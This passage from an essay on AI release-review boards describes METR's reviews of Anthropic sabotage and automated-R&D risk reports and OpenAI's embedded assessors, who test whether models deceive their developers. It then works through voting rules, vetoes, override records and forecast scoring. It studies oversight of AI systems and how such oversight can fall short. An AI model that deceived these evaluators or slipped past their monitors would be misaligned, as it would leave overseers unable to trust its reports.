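In early 2026, METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible and found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

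A release board never has post-launch evidence about the model it is reviewing. A critic who accepts a conclusion because of what happened after launch has not shown that the conclusion was justified before launch, so a board would be mistaken to read such a review as approval of its process.

The clearest example came in May, when METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on models automating research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. With only the evidence Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed.

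The weak point was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic relied mainly on their opinions because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the automated tests for the results to be informative. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains, the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. The survey's stated purpose was also to rule out a higher risk level, and it included questions about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lower people's answers.

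Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure was lopsided even if everyone behaved well, because nobody checked whether any of the 11 employees who gave the lowest answer had also misread the question. A board could easily make the same mistake with its members' private first judgments if it checked only the high estimates for misunderstandings. The secretary should put the same follow-up questions to every member.

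Anthropic could respond before publication. METR sent it a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14, and two finished versions on April 27. One version assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, mainly to the description of the survey result. METR dropped one significant issue and one minor issue from the second version but still judged the evidence inadequate. The expected corrections would make the report more accurate without making its argument much stronger. Because METR published both versions, readers could see what it had changed in response to Anthropic as well as what Anthropic had changed in response to METR.

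The agreement gave Anthropic a general veto over publication of the review and the right to remove sensitive information, and Anthropic used neither. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

By the autumn METR had much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment and held about fifteen interviews. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. As part of it, they reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July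 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Assigned critics could compare the public report with a private version. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that it was plausible the company exceeded 2. Both statements can be true, but the public one sounds more certain. A critic who sees only the public version can't notice the difference, and neither can a board member who receives only a summary. Anthropic has since acknowledged to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took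 no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's verdict on trust, although METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Redaction matters less inside a company, where the board and directors can read everything.

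In all four reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised how Anthropic reached it. This may be because the models posed little risk, but it also means that nobody has seen how Anthropic would respond if METR rejected a conclusion shortly before a valuable launch, which is when a critic matters most. The trustees have not pushed for such a test either. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they had not requested an outside review of the August report when it came out.

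### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates model behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines what happens inside models as they work. Sam Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

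Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms most fully. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the participants and provides computing power and office space, but no payment. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

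Disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the directors' Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. This is the best feature of the arrangement because OpenAI's directors will have a critique of the company's tests that its executives could not edit.

The public will see less, because OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An early warning would be most useful for those models.

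Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow Apollo to publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

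The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken remarks. It also lets the company control the evidence that is hardest to get any other way, because an employee's doubts about a decision may not appear in any document. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried employee who wants to remain unnoticed will probably not contact the team.

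Sydney Von Arx, who had also criticised the release of Astra, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow: only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

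The four groups do not all have the same role. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it will examine. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, so it is closer to a collaborator than a critic. Both kinds of work are useful, but a board should not count a collaborator's help as independent approval.

In September OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it could hold back criticism of the company's judgment until after the release in question. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least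 every quarter and a clear route for escalating disputes. The Transluce pilot has the escalation route but lasts only six weeks.

### Conditions for effective criticism

A board can have talented critics and still get little from them. These cases point to four conditions that a company controls.

The critics need access to the review file and the evidence behind it. METR found the error about training pressure by asking for details, and the survey problem by reading the questions employees had answered. An internal team should be able to request any record the drafters used and interview the testers without a manager present. If someone refuses a request, the team should report the refusal and its effect on the conclusions in its critique, as Transluce plans to do.

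The critics also need time before the decision. For a major release, they could join when testing begins, comment on the test plan, and see results as they arrive. They would then need only a few days at the end to finish the critique. But critics who spend weeks with the testers may come to share their assumptions, so one critic could stay away from the early work and read only the finished file.

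A third condition is that the critics' jobs are protected. The leader of an internal critique team should not depend for pay or promotion on an executive responsible for the launch, and the company should need the directors' approval to remove the leader. Outside critics need the company's permission to come back, so they might lose access to the next model if they write a harsh review. A company could reduce this pressure by agreeing to several assessments up front, or by letting the directors choose the assessors.

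Finally, the people who make the decision should have to answer the main objections in writing. Under Transluce's terms, the directors' committee receives its full report, but the terms do not mention any duty to reply. US transport law has a useful precedent. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for any refusal.

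A release board would need a faster version. The critics could submit a ranked list of their five most important objections, so that they can't stall a launch with a long list. The decision-maker would answer each one in about a paragraph before the release. In the invented case, the top objection might be that the filters let through 6 of 20 dangerous biology requests in the late test.

| Answer | What the decision-maker must supply |
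|---|---|
| The objection is right, and staff have fixed the problem | The result of a new test on the repaired filters |
| The objection is mistaken | The evidence against it, such as a log showing that the testers used an old version |
| The objection is right, but the release will go ahead | The reason the remaining risk is acceptable, and the result that would reverse the decision |
| Nobody knows yet | The test that would settle it, and the reason for releasing or holding the model in the meantime |

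The critics should see the answers to their objections before the launch and have a day to tell the directors if an answer doesn't address the objection. The person with the authority to decide still makes the decision and can overrule a good objection, but must first read it and sign the reason for overruling it.

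## From members' views to a decision

After members have heard the critics and written their second estimates, the board has to combine those estimates into one recommendation. Its decision rule can change the outcome even if nobody changes their mind.

### The release threshold

Suppose a serious failure would cost H, and holding the model back costs D whether or not the model is dangerous. If the chance of failure is p, releasing has an expected cost of p × H and holding costs D. Releasing is cheaper only when

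p < D ÷ H

With H = 10 and D = 1, the threshold is 10%. This matches the earlier comparison, in which a harmful release did nine times as much damage as a needless hold, because releasing a dangerous model does 9 more units of damage than holding it (10 instead of 1), and holding a safe model does 1 more unit than releasing it (1 instead of 0).

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, also rearrange the formula for cases where nobody can put numbers on how harmful each mistake would be. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection can ask whether failing to treat it would be at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly (0.94 ÷ 0.06). If not, the doctor should wait.

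If a board member estimates a 5% chance that a release would be harmful, a hold makes sense only if a harmful release is at least 19 times as bad as a needless hold. At 30%, it only has to be a little over twice as bad. If two members both estimate 5% but want different outcomes, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and more discussion of the test results won't settle that.

The directors should set the ratio before the review starts. The choice is a value judgment, so the people who test models have no special authority to make it. Anyone who sets the ratio after seeing the estimates can pick the outcome. In the hypothetical case of the seven reviewers, the mean estimate of 10.4% leads to a hold if H is 10 and a release if H is 5.

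A board can also ask for more tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors, with a range between them in which testing is the best choice. To see how this works for a release, suppose one more week of testing costs 0.1. The test would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and the board would hold any model it flagged. The expected cost is then

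0.1 + p × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) + (1 − p) × (0.1 × 1) = 0.2 + 2.7p

This is lower than the loss from releasing at once (10p) when p is above 2.7%, and lower than the loss from holding (1) when p is below 29.6%. Many close cases will fall in this range, so a board that argues only about whether to release or hold may overlook the best option.

### One set of estimates, two answers

The seven reviewers' first estimates were 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 20% and 30%. If they had to choose between release and hold at a 10% threshold, the outcome would depend on the decision rule.

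| Decision rule | Outcome | When the rule makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (10.4%) | Hold | Every estimate is equally likely to be right, including the extreme ones |
| Median (5%) | Release | Extreme estimates are probably mistakes or exaggerations |
| Majority vote (5 to 2) | Release | The same as for the median |
| Any member can veto | Hold | The most worried member probably knows something the others don't |

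The argument for using the mean is that the expected harm from a release rises in proportion to the risk. If the board has no idea which member is right, it should weight each estimate equally, and the mean then gives the expected harm. The median does not reflect how worried the outlying members are. If the specialist had written 90% instead of 30%, the mean would have risen to 19%, but the median would have stayed at 5%.

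The mean is easier to manipulate than the median. If the specialist had written 26%, the mean would have fallen to 9.9% and the board would have released the model. A member who wants a particular outcome can exaggerate their estimate to get it. The median protects against this, and so does a majority vote. The two always give the same answer when an odd number of members apply the same threshold. A stricter voting rule can reverse the outcome again. If release required three quarters of the votes, five votes out of seven would be one too few.

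None of these rules takes account of why the specialist wrote 30%. Suppose all the members see the late test result and revise their estimates to 8%, 12%, 15%, 15%, 18%, 22% and 28%. The mean is now 16.9%, the median is 15%, and six of the seven estimates are above the threshold, so every rule in the table leads to a hold. When the mean and the median fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the board should first check whether the outlying members know something the others don't.

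### The jury theorem and the shared file

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, all are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If seven members are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that colleagues who share evidence and training don't have independent errors, even if they vote in secret.

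When all members of a review board read the same file, adding members can improve the accuracy of a majority vote only up to a limit. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as a jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading. For example, the wind might blow an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. The hair would mislead even a perfect juror, so adding jurors wouldn't help.

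The table applies their model to a release board. Each member is right 70% of the time in every row, but the rows differ in how often the file points to the wrong answer.

| Chance that the file is misleading | Majority of 7 is right | Majority of 15 is right | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% | 89% | 90% |
| 20% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

When the file is misleading, voting makes the right answer less likely. In the 10% row, a single member reading a misleading file has a 25% chance of reaching the right answer, but a majority vote of seven members has only a 7% chance. A board that suspects a test is faulty therefore gains more from a different test than from another member.

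Majority voting makes a board less likely both to approve dangerous models and to reject safe ones only if members are right more often than not about dangerous models and also about safe ones. Being right most of the time overall isn't enough if one answer is usually correct. If one model in ten is dangerous, a member who approves every model is right 90% of the time, and so is a board of such members, but they never catch a dangerous model.

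### What a veto costs

Giving every member a veto lets a single alert member stop a dangerous release, but it can also block many safe ones. If each of seven members wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the board would block about 52% of safe releases (1 − 0.9⁷).

The board could instead require more than one objection. The next table assumes that members object to 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that H is 10 and D is 1.

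| Objections needed to block a release | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.02% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.15 |
| 4 (a majority) | 0.3% | 12.6% | 0.22 |

The best rule here is to block a release when at least three members object, and this blocks releases that a majority would approve. If a failure were 100 times as bad as a hold, the best threshold would be two objections. Letting any one member veto a release minimizes expected harm only when a failure is more than about 940 times as bad as a hold. Some people think a catastrophe would be that much worse than a delay, and for them a veto is reasonable.

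The numbers are invented, and real colleagues' errors are not independent. If all seven members always made the same mistakes, a veto would block only 10% of safe models, but it would catch no more dangerous ones than a single reviewer would. When members know different things, a veto catches more of the dangerous models but also blocks more of the safe ones.

A board can keep most of the protection with less delay by letting any member demand one more test instead of a hold. If the test takes a tenth as long as a hold, a needless objection causes a tenth of the delay. The member should have to name the test and the result that would settle the matter, and each member should get only one request per review.

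### Voting against one's own evidence

These calculations assume that members vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that requiring unanimity can give people a reason to vote against it. In their jury model, the rule can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and adding jurors can make wrongful convictions more likely.

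The same reasoning applies to a board that needs all seven votes to release a model. One member's vote changes the outcome only if the other six vote for release. A member with worrying evidence may therefore conclude that, if their vote matters, the other six must have seen something reassuring. If those six voted honestly, the chance that the model was dangerous would be only about 0.1%, using the numbers in the table above. The member would then do better to ignore the worrying evidence and vote for release.

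If everyone did this, a vote to release would reveal nothing about a member's evidence. In equilibrium, members with worrying evidence would vote for release some of the time, 56% in this example. The board would then block 27% of safe models and release 7.5% of dangerous ones. Requiring three objections to block a release would reduce both error rates, and no member could then improve the result by voting against their own evidence.

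People behave partly as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found that many participants under a unanimity rule voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different outcomes, much as the theory predicted. But when participants could talk first, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule.

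This result supports putting more effort into the discussion than into the voting rule. It may not hold for every board, because participants in the laboratory lost nothing by talking. When people do lose something by communicating, the differences between voting rules return. A board member who speaks up can lose a manager's goodwill, so the rule probably matters more on a board than it did in the laboratory.

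*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* supports unanimity by adding communication and mistrials to the jury model, which can give jurors a reason to vote honestly again. For a release board, the equivalent of a mistrial is another round of tests, which is a further reason to let an objection trigger a test.

Requiring more agreement might also make members more patient. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, presents a model in which committees that need more agreement deliberate longer and decide more accurately, while majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. On a board of seven that decides by majority, four people who want to meet a launch date could end the review by themselves. But Feddersen said in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. Neither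 view is based on observing release boards, but a fixed minimum period for discussion would protect against impatience under any rule.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a few European rabbits to Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate how, when several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides for everyone, even if all of them mean well.

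The problem arises across AI companies. If five companies could each release a similar dangerous model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release it. A careful board can keep its own company from making this mistake, but it can't prevent a release by another company.

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse, because the member who most overestimates the danger decides. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position ask whether they would still hold their view if they were the only one who disagreed. In their model, the amount of evidence a person should require before acting alone rises quickly with the number of people who could act.

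The outcome of the test depends on the member. The biosecurity specialist knows that the others disagree because they haven't seen the late result, so their optimism is no reason to back down. The outside adviser has read the same file as everyone else and so has more reason to doubt their own view. A veto is therefore safest with a member who can point to evidence the others lack, but in that case the board should simply share the evidence.

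If members still disagree after sharing evidence, Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to the group, for example by majority vote. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", so the adviser's 20% would stay on the record.

The best objection to their advice is that lone actors have sometimes been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would probably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. But they add that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that acting alone may have helped mainly because people were otherwise too deferential.

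That reply matters for a release board because its members may also be too deferential. If fear keeps them from raising half their objections, blocking a release after two objections may work about as well as blocking it after three or four would on a candid board. Removing the fear would be better, but a company that can't do so has a reason to require fewer objections to block a release.

### Advice, binding decisions and written overrides

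An advisory board can tell the chief executive that its members' estimates range from 8% to 28%, that six of the seven members favour a hold, and why the seventh doesn't. The chief executive can then disregard all of this without anyone outside the meeting noticing.

A board whose decisions are binding can stop a launch that the chief executive wants. It needs a rule for deadlocks, and its members have to answer for the result. This power may also undermine the board over time, because executives who can't overrule it have a stronger reason to fill it with people who will agree with them. The board therefore needs members who are not appointed or dismissed by the executives.

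In a third arrangement, the chief executive can overrule the review board only in writing, before the launch, with a copy to the directors. British ministers work under a similar rule. When a department's most senior official thinks a spending plan is improper or poor value, the official can ask the minister for a written direction to proceed. The minister can still go ahead, but the official sends the direction to the public auditor, and the department normally publishes it.

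The written override is probably the best choice for a board of employees. It leaves the decision with someone who can answer for the whole company, and it takes the chief executive perhaps an hour. But overrides can become a formality. To prevent this, the directors could meet after every override and review the arrangement if the chief executive overrules the board more than once or twice a year. The chief executive should also have to write an override when going ahead before the board has reported, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid writing one would be to act before the board reports.

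### If the chief executive can ignore the board

Good procedure matters less if the chief executive can ignore the result. Better deliberation would not have stopped Microsoft's 2022 test in India, which went ahead without the joint board's approval. An executive is also most likely to reject advice when following it is expensive, so the board may have the least influence over the releases that matter most.

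But chief executives often don't know the answer. Better procedure can change the outcome when a chief executive would follow a clear warning but otherwise wouldn't receive it, as happened with the senior officials who approved the *Challenger* launch. It also helps the people who can overrule the chief executive, since directors can't easily challenge a decision if they don't know that six of seven specialists opposed it.

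If the chief executive has already decided to release a model and the directors won't intervene, a careful review may only make the release look more responsible than it was. One warning sign that staff and outsiders could look for is that the review board has never changed a launch. A long run of approvals doesn't prove that the review board is powerless, because the models may all have been safe enough, but the directors should ask about it.

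### What the record should contain

A decision record should let someone who was not at the meeting work out what members believed, what changed their minds and who took responsibility. This example uses the members' revised estimates.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and threshold | Will the safeguards fail seriously within six months of release? Hold at 10% or above, as the directors decided before testing |
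| First judgments | 2% to 30%, with a mean of 10.4% and a median of 5% |
| Estimates after discussion | 8% to 28%, with a mean of 16.9% and a median of 15% |
| Reasons for the changes | Six members raised their estimates after learning that the filters let through 6 of 20 dangerous biology requests |
| Recommendation | Hold the model until staff repair and retest the filters (6 to 1) |
| Minority statement | One member puts the risk at 8% and would release the model to 1,000 vetted customers during the retest |
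| Decider's reasons | The chief executive accepts the hold because a short delay costs little and the retest could bring the risk below 10% |
| Conditions for reopening | The repaired filters stop all 300 dangerous requests in a new test. The board meets again on 25 March in any case |

The record should keep the whole range of first judgments, because an average of 10% could come from seven people who all wrote 10% or from a group split between 2% and 30%. Only the directors' copy should include members' names.

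Members who disagree with the recommendation should be able to attach a minority statement of about a page, which the majority can answer but not edit. In it, the member should give their estimate, the main reason for it, the decision they prefer and the evidence that would change their mind. If the member writes only "I have serious concerns", the decider has nothing to check. Members who think a hold is unnecessary, like the product lead in this example, should have the same right to attach a statement.

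When giving reasons, the decider should respond to the minority statement and specify which costs and benefits mattered. If the chief executive releases a model because a rival is about to release something similar, the record should include that reason even though the board's risk estimate didn't. Otherwise a later reader might think the chief executive had disputed the estimate.

For each condition for reopening a decision, the board should name an event, a person to watch for it and a deadline for the board to meet. For example, it might reopen a release decision if two outside researchers report the same way to bypass the filters within a week. OpenAI already has to document what would invalidate its justification for accepting a risk. A decision to hold a release needs conditions too, or the hold may continue long after staff have fixed the problem.

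Such a record could help someone sue the company, so its lawyers may object to keeping one. If a model causes harm, a document showing that one member put the risk at 30% would look bad in court. This could tempt companies to keep vague minutes, but a record can also show that the company took a warning seriously and acted on it. A company that could not defend its reasons for a release in writing should probably reconsider the release.

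### Scoring forecasts afterwards

The record also lets a company find out whose estimates are accurate. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A lower average over many forecasts is better.

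If the true chance of an event is p and a member forecasts f, the member's expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second part is smallest when f equals p, so members get their best expected score by writing what they believe. Exaggerating to move the board's mean would worsen a member's expected score.

One outcome reveals very little. In the invented case the true chance of failure was 25%.

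| Forecast | Score if the safeguards fail | Score if they hold | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product lead, 2% | 0.960 | 0.000 | 0.240 |
| Mean of first judgments, 10.4% | 0.803 | 0.011 | 0.209 |
| Biosecurity specialist, 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.190 |

The specialist has the best expected score of the three, but the product lead will get the best actual score three times out of four. A company would need more than 60 such forecasts to have a 95% chance of ranking these two correctly. At four major releases a year, that would take over 15 years.

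Rarer events are even harder to learn from. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a member who forecasts 1% has an expected score of 0.009900, compared with 0.009981 for a member who underestimates the risk tenfold, at 0.1%. No board will ever make enough forecasts to detect that difference.

Companies therefore need to score practice forecasts, whose outcomes arrive within weeks. Good questions concern steps on the way to a serious failure:

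- Will outside testers get past the biology filters within 30 days?
- Will the monitors miss more than 5% of the attacks that staff plant?
- Will staff have to correct any of the main test results within two months?

Staff can answer these questions whether the board releases the model or holds it, as long as testing continues. Twenty questions per review would produce 80 forecasts a year from each member, though questions about the same model are not fully independent. The secretary should include some events that members expect to happen and some that they don't, so that nobody can score well by always giving a low probability.

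Skill at these questions may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. A member who predicts filter tests well could still misjudge how much harm an attacker would do after getting past the filters. But if a member is often badly wrong about next month's tests, the board has good reason to discount that member's six-month estimate.

The secretary can also score the mean, the median and the chair's own estimate on the same questions. After a year or two, the company would have some evidence about which of them to compare with the threshold.
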